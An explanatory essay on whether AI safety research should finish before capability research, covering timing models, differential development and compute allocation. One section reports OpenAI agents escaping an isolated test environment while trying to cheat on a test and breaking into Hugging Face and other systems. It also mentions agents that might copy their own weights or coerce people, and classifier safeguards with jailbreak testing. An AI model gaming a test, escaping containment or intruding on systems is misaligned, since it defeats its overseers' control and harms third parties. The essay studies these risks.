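# Sequencing AI safety research and capability research, and whether more safety research is beneficial

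## What are safety research and capability research, and what does it mean to put one first?

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. The leading AI companies do both. Sequencing the two means finishing a particular piece of safety work before a particular capability goes into use. This is a narrower idea than saying that safety matters more or deserves more money. A company could spend most of its budget on safety and still get the order wrong if it finished a safeguard needed for a new model a year after the model went into use.

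### The two kinds of research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides the research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that happen anyway. Work in the last area may not involve an AI system at all. For example, repairing power grid software faster counts as safety research because it limits the harm from an AI-assisted attack.

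Filtering training data is a clear case of safety research. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and they can first filter out documents that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The trained model then contains less information about weapons, and the filtering gives it no new capabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is an example of capability research. A model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to the correct ones. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place it among the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and they attribute a growing share of recent capability gains to such techniques.

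Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs to both kinds. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers like the ones they rate highly. The model becomes safer if raters mark down instructions for making a bomb and more useful if they mark up clear and complete answers, and a single training run generally has both effects. Because the definitions go by purpose rather than effect, research that raises capability can still be safety research. Researchers disagree about how far the two can be separated in practice, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed judging a project by how it changes the balance between safety and capability.

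Investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, according to Bengio and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus*, so anyone who wants safety work to finish first wants something the market does not currently provide.

### Which step has to wait

A demand that capability work should wait is incomplete until it names the step that waits. Developers build AI systems in overlapping stages, which the *International AI Safety Report* follows from the collection of data to the updates after release. Four points along the way matter for sequencing:

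- Research is finished when people know how to produce a capability, perhaps from trials on small models. Nothing dangerous is running yet, but nobody can recall a method once it is public.
- Training turns the method into a working model. The first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and further rounds of training and testing follow.
- Internal deployment begins when the company puts the model to work on its own tasks, such as writing code or running experiments.
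- Release makes the model available to customers or the public. The company may keep it on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw the model, or it may publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

The word "deployment" covers both internal use and release, but people who talk about "testing before deployment" usually mean before release. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts with little supervision. According to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an agent that only its developer is using might sabotage further AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping it. A test in the week before launch would be too late to prevent any of these harms, some of which could happen during training.

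OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two rules about when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If the capability is "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, there are two levels because a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

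The stricter rule came into play in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had trained but not yet released. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Training, as well as release, therefore had to wait for stronger safeguards.

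Safety work also has stages, and a method may be known long before anyone uses it. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had not adopted them. Similarly, in the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that block unauthorized use. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, recounts that the armed forces resented the locks and took years to adopt them, and that someone may deliberately have set the codes to a row of zeros. A fair comparison of timing therefore looks at when a safeguard is working in practice and when a capability is in use, since the dates of research papers can mislead.

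### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of managing risk through the order of inventions its present name, differential technological development. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) is about disasters that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot (a microscopic robot that builds copies of itself), a single violation could be fatal. But people do have some power over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom proposed using that power to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology,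 he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could attack. In biotechnology, he wanted societies to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

Sandberg's historical example is vaccines and long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come second. If they had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

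People who accept Bostrom's principle often disagree about which technologies are protective. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellectual ability, among the ways humanity might end, yet he also argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defense, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective. He also objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, its early arrival makes matters worse. Another of his examples is a missile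 shield, which looks defensive but may make a country that feels safe behind it readier to strike first.

Bostrom restated the principle in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where AI had become the main danger. According to Betz's outline of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), societies should hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that make an existential catastrophe more likely, and speed up helpful ones, especially those that lower existential risks from nature or other technologies. In Betz's outline, the principle supports slowing the development of superintelligence. Another argument in *Superintelligence* supports starting the research early, because society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed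 and leaves more years for preparation. This argument concerns how long the approach to superintelligence lasts and does not depend on any particular safeguard coming first.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from extinction scenarios to ordinary technology policy. Their model is climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies ahead of others helps limit the damage from fossil fuels. They ask how governments, funders and companies could change the order in which innovations arrive to reduce a specific risk, and they name three types of technology worth advancing early, which Sandberg, a co-author, explains in his own chapter. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the risky technology, as encryption that a quantum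 computer cannot break would. A substitute, such as solar power, delivers the same benefit with less risk. AI has candidates for each type. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them, and a customer can buy a narrow program that does one job instead of a general agent.

Much of AI safety research produces procedures rather than devices, so it matters how broadly "technology" is defined. In a post about the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the team saw merit in a definition that includes methods, techniques and institutional design.

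The approach requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, but their claims for the idea grew more modest over time. The October 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* presented it as a principle of responsible innovation, and a later revision presented it as one lens among several. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped Bostrom's term from its title. Sandberg adds that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. It is therefore easier to argue for putting safety first when considering a specific safeguard against a specific danger than when considering safety and capability research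 as a whole.

### Ordering, gradualness and distance

People may want a technology to come later for any of three reasons, each of which calls for different actions. Benchtop DNA synthesizers, for example, let a laboratory print genetic sequences without ordering them from a supplier. The fear is that somebody will print a dangerous virus.

One critic wants reliable software that screens every requested sequence to exist before the machines go on sale. This concern is about ordering, so the remedy is to fund the screening software and hold back the machines until it works. Sales can start next spring if the software works by then, but even a twenty-year delay will not have achieved its purpose if the software still doesn't work.

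A second critic wants the technology introduced gradually. She would let a few laboratories buy machines that print short sequences, watch what happens, and then allow longer sequences in small steps. That way, problems show up while they are still small, and regulators can work on a technology they have seen in use. She might accept the first sales before the screening software is complete.

A third critic wants the machines to arrive in twenty years instead of two, so that laws, norms and institutions have time to develop, including some that nobody has thought of yet. He would slow the whole field even if the screening software were due next spring.

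Delay is an unreliable stand-in for ordering, though it often serves as one because the later the machine arrives, the more likely it is that the screening already exists. Suppose it is 2026, the machine is due in 2030 and the screening is due in 2034. Delaying the machine by three years would still leave it a year ahead of the screening. A general slowdown that doubles the remaining time for both would move the machine to 2034 and the screening to 2042, widening the dangerous gap from four years to eight. Extra money that brings the screening forward to 2029 would correct the order without delaying the machine.

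People may call to "slow down AI" for any of these reasons, and often for several at once. Sequencing concerns the first reason, so its advocates have to say which safeguard is missing and which system should wait for it.

The first question is whether it matters which kind of research finishes first, assuming both eventually get done. The second is whether more safety research is always an improvement. Answering one doesn't settle the other. More safety research doesn't change the order if capability research speeds up by as much, and a company can let safety research finish first by delaying a training run, without hiring more safety researchers.

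## What goes wrong if capability work finishes first?

If capability work finishes first, someone may use the system before its safeguard exists, which can do a great deal of harm. Finishing the safeguard first has little downside, because having one before it is needed does no harm. The order therefore matters even if both kinds of research eventually get done.

### Two dates

Take a single capability and the safety work it requires. Let T_C be the date on which the capability is ready, and T_S the date on which researchers have done enough safety work for someone to deploy it safely. Safe deployment needs both, so it cannot happen before the later of the two dates:

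earliest safe deployment = max(T_C, T_S)

If safety research finishes first, its results go unused until capability research finishes at T_C, when developers can deploy immediately. Funders will have spent money earlier than necessary, and some of the work may not fit the system that developers end up building, but the wait puts nobody at risk.

If capability work finishes first, there is a waiting period from T_C to T_S during which developers have a system they cannot yet use safely. They can leave it unused and forgo the benefits, or deploy it anyway. Even if one developer waits, a rival with the same capability may deploy.

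Faster capability research brings safe deployment forward only when safety work is already ahead. When safety work is behind, finishing capability work earlier (an earlier T_C) lengthens the wait between T_C and safe deployment without changing the date of safe deployment.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a common argument for hurrying before arguing against a race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If AGI that acts as its designers intend would bring large benefits, then, all else being equal, it is better to have them sooner. But those benefits depend on safety work as well as capability work, so the argument supports speeding up whichever would finish later. When safety work is behind, that means speeding up safety work.

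An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the wait can matter. Suppose that using a certain system without its safeguard would be disastrous, and that in each month of the wait there is a 5% chance that somebody does so, given that nobody has yet. (Statisticians call this chance per unit of time a hazard.) The probability of disaster is then 5% for a one-month wait and 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, for a 12-month wait.

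| Change | Capability ready | Safety work done | Earliest safe deployment | Wait | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2029 | 12 months | 46% |
| Safety six months sooner | January 2028 | July 2028 | July 2028 | 6 months | 26% |
| Capability six months sooner | July 2027 | January 2029 | January 2029 | 18 months | 60% |
| Both six months sooner | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2028 | 12 months | 46% |
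| Capability six months later | July 2028 | January 2029 | January 2029 | 6 months | 26% |

Speeding up safety work is the only change in the table that both lowers the risk and brings the benefits forward. Delaying the capability lowers the risk by the same amount but does not change the safe date. On these assumptions, delaying the capability postpones its safe use only if the delay pushes T_C past T_S.

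The hazard is unlikely to stay constant. It would rise if more organizations learned to build the system over time, and faster safety work would then remove the last and most dangerous months of the wait.

### When nobody knows the dates

Safety researchers can't relax just because they expect to finish first. The finish dates for both safety and capability research are guesses, so the expected lead could disappear.

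Suppose planners expect the capability and safety work to finish at the same time, but each is equally likely to finish a year early, on time or a year late. In two of the nine equally likely combinations, safety finishes a year after capability, and in one it finishes two years after. With the same 5% monthly hazard, the overall chance of disaster is 18%.

Now suppose planners start the safety work earlier and expect it to finish a year before the capability work. Trouble arises in only one of the nine combinations, where the safety work finishes a year late and the capability work a year early, and the overall chance of trouble falls to 5%. An expected lead of two years removes that chance. If planners instead expect the safety work to finish a year after the capability work, the chance is 40%.

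So it is worth speeding up safety work that is already expected to finish first, although each extra year of lead helps less than the one before. Past some point, the money would do more good elsewhere.

T_S is also harder to observe than T_C. A developer can usually tell whether a system performs a task, but it is much harder to tell whether a safeguard will hold against people who have not attacked it yet, or whether a model will behave in use as it did in testing. A careful developer may therefore deploy too early by mistake.

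### The safety range and the capability frontier

AI development is a long series of systems, each more capable than the last, so a single pair of dates can't describe it. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses two quantities instead. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. The main task is to keep the capability frontier within the safety range.

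This picture includes the two-date model. For any level of capability, T_C is the date the frontier reaches that level, and T_S is the date the safety range reaches it. The frontier stays within the safety range only if T_S is no later than T_C at every level.

A lead at one level can therefore run out at a higher one. Suppose a developer's safety work starts a year ahead, and each new generation of models takes nine months to build and twelve months to make safe. Safety work finishes first for three generations, but the lead shrinks by three months each time and is gone by the fourth. The fifth generation then faces a three-month wait for safety work, the sixth a six-month wait, and so on.

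Carlsmith names three things that keep the frontier inside the range: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which lets a developer see where the danger lies; and capability restraint, the ability to hold back until the range catches up. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime safely, but they also need a flashlight good enough to see it and the discipline to stand still while the lamp works.

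In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith, who now works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that the time available for safety research still matters even if AI systems do most of it. Automation would shorten the delay needed, but someone would still have to hold back frontier capability work until the safety research is finished.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his picture is simplified. Capability has many dimensions, and a developer might be well prepared for a model's chemistry skills but badly prepared for its hacking skills. Safety also comes in degrees, though he thinks the picture works for any fixed standard of acceptable risk. Finally, the simple version does not separate development from deployment, and events in 2026 showed how much that distinction can matter.

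### A release that waited

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic kept the model from the general public because of this jump in capability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited set of partners, who used the model to defend computer systems.

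In the two-date model, T_C had passed but T_S had not. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The company planned to introduce and improve them first with an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

After a nine-week wait, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, its first model in the same class as Mythos Preview for general use, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model. The other, Mythos 5, has some of the safeguards lifted and went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview.

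Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes safeguards in which separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would defeat the safeguards generally. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

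Anthropic reached this point quickly partly because it accepted crude safeguards. The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they also trigger on harmless requests, and at launch they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. That was a real loss for most outside biologists, who could not use Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, as Anthropic's own protein designers had. A crude safeguard can be ready long before a precise one, so T_S depends partly on how much usefulness a developer will give up.

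While the public waited for access, Project Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Willison thought giving trusted teams this extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Restricted use of this kind gets some of the safety work done, because an attacker who later gets a similar model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough, but on June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company shut off both configurations for every customer. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so it is hard to say whether officials thought the safeguards were too weak or objected to something else. Access returned on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in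 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode shows that a company can hold back a finished product and use the time to prepare it, but it is weaker evidence about long waits. At the hypothetical risk of 5% a month, a nine-week wait has only about a 10% chance of failing, so most waits of that length would end well even though a year-long wait would fail nearly half the time.

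### Danger before release

A model can cause harm even if its developer withholds it from release. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had not been instructed to attack anyone. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they also breached a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

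OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never intended to release. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. One OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp their significance. A security alert on July 19 led to the discovery, and OpenAI disclosed its role two days later.

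A rule against releasing a model before its safeguards are ready would not have prevented this breach, which would have happened even if OpenAI had never released the model.

OpenAI also had relevant safeguards but had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to try to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. It also concluded that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI reached both findings already knowing what had gone wrong, so the safeguards might have worked less well at the time. Still, the main failure was that OpenAI had put protections in place for release but not for an earlier stage, rather than the timing of the research.

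Each stage of development therefore needs its own pair of dates. For a dangerous model, the first deadline for safety work comes before anyone trains or tests it with access to tools. That may be months before launch, and the deadline applies even if the model is never launched. This is awkward because tests of dangerous abilities are themselves safety work. OpenAI ran such tests with weaker safeguards to learn what its models could do and what protection the public versions would need.

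OpenAI immediately paused the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. In August it announced further steps, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, in addition to the hold on its largest planned run. It moved safety and alignment research into the newly secured computing environments before other work. It also began requiring monitoring whenever its stronger models are trained or tested with tools, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

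OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the breach was not the only reason for the new safeguards, and also cited Astra, the unreleased model that might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that the breach forced a pause in training, Axios reported.

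Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the principle in terms close to the two-date model. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies have enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take it by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. On this view, a two-week pause is too short if the safeguards need three weeks and too long if they need one. Competition may not leave room for such flexibility. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

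### What waiting costs

The illustration above includes only the risk of deploying too soon. Waiting also leads to deaths if the system would have saved lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million during a year-long wait. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure their diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

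He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and leaves out those who might live later. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with a superintelligence's medicine they would have 1,400, which is roughly what they would get if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

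(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answer changes, because safety work lowers the risk year by year. Let P be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. One more year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × P. It also costs about m₀ × (1 − P), where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes (1 in 40) and 1 − P is the chance that the launch would have worked. After a small correction for m₁, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), the gain and the loss balance when

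P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

It follows that people should launch as soon as the risk falls to this level, whatever it was at the start. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the level is about 19%. If it removes half, the level is about 3%. Some of the resulting waits, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives them, are:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% at the start | 50% at the start | 80% at the start |
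|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense here only when the risk starts high and safety work lowers it at a moderate rate. If safety work progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting barely lowers the risk.

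In Bostrom's formula, there has been enough safety work at T_S, the date on which the remaining risk becomes worth taking. T_S therefore depends on what people value as well as on what researchers achieve. Someone who accepted Bostrom's figures and cared only about people now alive might consider a 19% chance of human extinction low enough, but someone who also cared about all later generations would not. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best on this wider view if they make extinction less likely. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the narrower, person-affecting view is correct.

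Even people who share the view may choose different launch dates, depending on how much they value future years. In Bostrom's basic model, if there is no safety progress and a 50% risk that everyone dies, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best choice is never to launch.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom weighs, and he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks. If so, the people in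 charge of a launch may be satisfied with the safety work before everyone else should be.

Bostrom's more detailed model gives a reason to doubt that safety work should finish first. It splits the time before launch into the years until AGI is built and a deliberate pause afterwards. In one scenario, AGI is due in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk per year until then. Once researchers can study the real system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 20% and people can choose when to build AGI and when to launch it, the best plan is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launch.

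This plan puts capability first on purpose. Whether it works depends on how much safety work has to wait for the finished system and on everyone leaving the system alone during the pause. At the invented risk of 5% a month, somebody would break a 1.3-year pause about 55% of the time. Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control of the timing, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall, which he takes as a reason to keep the pause short. But people can shorten a pause either by launching with more of the risk remaining or by doing more of the safety work before the capability arrives.

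## Does more safety research help if nothing else changes?

Since safety work that finishes early puts nobody at risk while it waits, doing more of it looks like a change that nobody could object to. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. At any given level of capability, extra safety knowledge makes a catastrophe less likely, or at worst leaves the chance unchanged.
2. Safety knowledge that nobody uses does no harm.
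3. Therefore, extra safety knowledge never makes a catastrophe more likely.

The argument is a *ceteris paribus* one, from the Latin for "other things equal". It works only if nothing else changes when researchers learn more, and five things have to stay fixed:

- **When each capability arrives.** A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might also help a company build a stronger model sooner.
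- **Whether developers deploy.** A new safeguard may persuade a company to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back.
- **Who adopts the results.** A catalog of ways to trick a model helps developers who fix the weaknesses, but it also helps attackers who copy the tricks.
- **Whether the results are right.** A test that wrongly clears dangerous models is worse than no test if people rely on it.
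- **What the people and computers would otherwise have done.** Researchers who join a safety project leave some other job, and the chips they use could have served customers or trained a model.

Even with all five fixed, the conclusion is only that more safety research does no harm. That gives no reason to think that the next safety project is worth its cost, or that it will lower the risk at all.

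### Three effects on risk

The full effect of more safety research on the risk of catastrophe has three parts:

change in risk = direct effect + effect through capability dates + effect through developers' behavior

In the notation of calculus, let R be the probability of catastrophe, S the amount of safety knowledge and D how willing developers are to deploy, with T_C again the capability date. Then

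dR/dS = ∂R/∂S + (∂R/∂T_C × dT_C/dS) + (∂R/∂D × dD/dS)

The direct effect, ∂R/∂S, is how much extra knowledge changes R when dates and behavior stay the same. The middle term covers safety research that speeds up or slows down capability research. The last term covers developers who take more risk because they feel better protected. The ceteris paribus argument is only about the direct effect.

Suppose the risk is 20% and a new monitoring method would directly lower it by 4 percentage points. If the same research adds 1 point by making a dangerous capability arrive sooner, and developers become less cautious and add 2 more, the risk falls only to 19%. If developers' reduced caution adds 4 points instead of 2, the risk rises to 21%, even though the method works equally well.

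The size of the direct effect depends on whether the research is correct and which developers adopt it. Suppose the 4-point reduction requires the method to be right and every developer to use it. If there is a 50% chance that it is right, and the developers who adopt it account for half of the risk, the expected reduction is 1 point. A mistaken result does direct damage only when somebody acts on it, such as by deploying a model or dropping an older safeguard.

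The resources that safety research uses are a separate matter, unless they would otherwise have affected the risk. The easiest case to overlook is when they would have gone to other safety research. If ten people leave a project that would have lowered the risk by 2 points for one that lowers it by half a point, the risk ends up 1.5 points higher than if they had stayed, even though the new project does some good.

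### Safety knowledge in the hazard

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a model that quantifies both the direct effect and the resources. In the model, a regulator decides how a single AI company divides its compute (the capacity of its chips) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate coding, ends when AI outperforms top experts, and lasts 18 months at full speed. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

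At any moment, the hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and speed is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is a risk per month. A model in use has new opportunities every month to act against its developers' intentions, so this risk adds up even if progress stops. The term k(F) is a risk per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, calls the monthly risk "state hazard" and the risk of advancing "step hazard".

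The distinction matters because a company that slows down is exposed to the monthly hazard for longer but still faces the same step hazard. Suppose that at some level of capability the monthly hazard is 0.04, and that the next tenth of the way to the endpoint carries a step hazard of 0.03. A company that covers this distance in one month accumulates 0.07 of hazard, while one that takes two months accumulates 0.11. The slower company is safer only if it learns enough in the extra month to cut its total hazard by more than 36%.

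Safety knowledge, S, reduces both kinds of hazard. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves all the hazard that follows, because e^(−0.69) is about one half. A given increase in S therefore removes a fixed proportion of future hazard, so it has no benefit if it comes after the danger has passed.

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's baseline probability is 75%, which corresponds to an H of 1.39. If extra knowledge halves the hazard from the first day, H falls to 0.69 and the probability to 50%. The probability falls by a third rather than half because a catastrophe can happen only once, and at such high risk, some of the removed hazard would have come after control was already lost.

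Now let the same knowledge arrive halfway through capability development. The baseline puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half. The first quarter of the 1.39 stays at full size, the rest is half as large, and the total is 0.87, which gives a probability of 58%. The following figures come from applying the baseline's formulas to other arrival dates:

| When the extra knowledge arrives | Capability gained by then | Hazard still to come | Probability of catastrophe |
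|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | none | 100% | 50% |
| Month 11 | one quarter | 91% | 53% |
| Month 15 | one half | 75% | 58% |
| Month 17 | three quarters | 48% | 65% |
| Month 18 | all | none | 75% |

Progress accelerates so sharply in this scenario that the halfway point comes in month 15 of 18. An eleven-month delay loses 3 percentage points, while the last month alone accounts for a loss of 10. Safety work can therefore start quite late and still do most of its good, provided it is in place for the final few months. But this is of little help to planners who can't tell when those months will begin.

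### What extra compute buys

Real knowledge accumulates gradually, and in Gan's model the rate depends on the share of compute that safety research gets. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With a safety share of s, it learns at

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

times the original rate. Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something about safety just from studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by half.

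If customers give up the compute and the shares stay constant throughout, the results are:

| Safety research | Customers | Services customers lose during the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | none | 75% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 58% |
| 30.7% | 19.3% | 34.5% | 41% |
| 45.7% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 31% |

Between the top two rows, each percentage point of compute added to safety lowers the probability by about 1.8 points. By the last row, the reduction is only about 0.6 points. Meanwhile, customers miss each further unit of compute more, because they have less left. In this model, extra safety compute always helps, but for anyone who values the services, the loss of services eventually outweighs the benefit.

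When the company uses the compute for safety research also matters. With the loss to customers fixed at 11.5% of services, or about two months' worth, giving safety research a constant share of compute lowers the probability from 75% to 58%. Giving it 26% until capability has risen by three tenths, and 5% after that, lowers the probability to 52%. The best twelve-stage schedule that Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research, drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, and lowers the probability to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

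Spending early, or "front-loading", helps partly because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the table of arrival dates shows that very little of the hazard falls in the first eleven months. Customers also lose less when the same share of compute is given up early, while the fleet of chips is small and the model it runs is weak.

Safety research done early, while the company has fewer chips, uses less compute, but that would be no advantage if it also produced less learning. The case for starting early therefore relies heavily on the assumption that learning depends on the share of compute used, not the amount. The company's chips multiply eightfold over the 18 months, yet a third of the small early fleet is assumed to produce as much learning per month as a third of the large late one. If half the learning grew instead with the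 square root of the compute used, the growth of the fleet would no longer favor early research. The company would do better to save some compute for later if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but according to Gan, productivity would have to more than triple over the period before that could happen.

### Which assumptions matter

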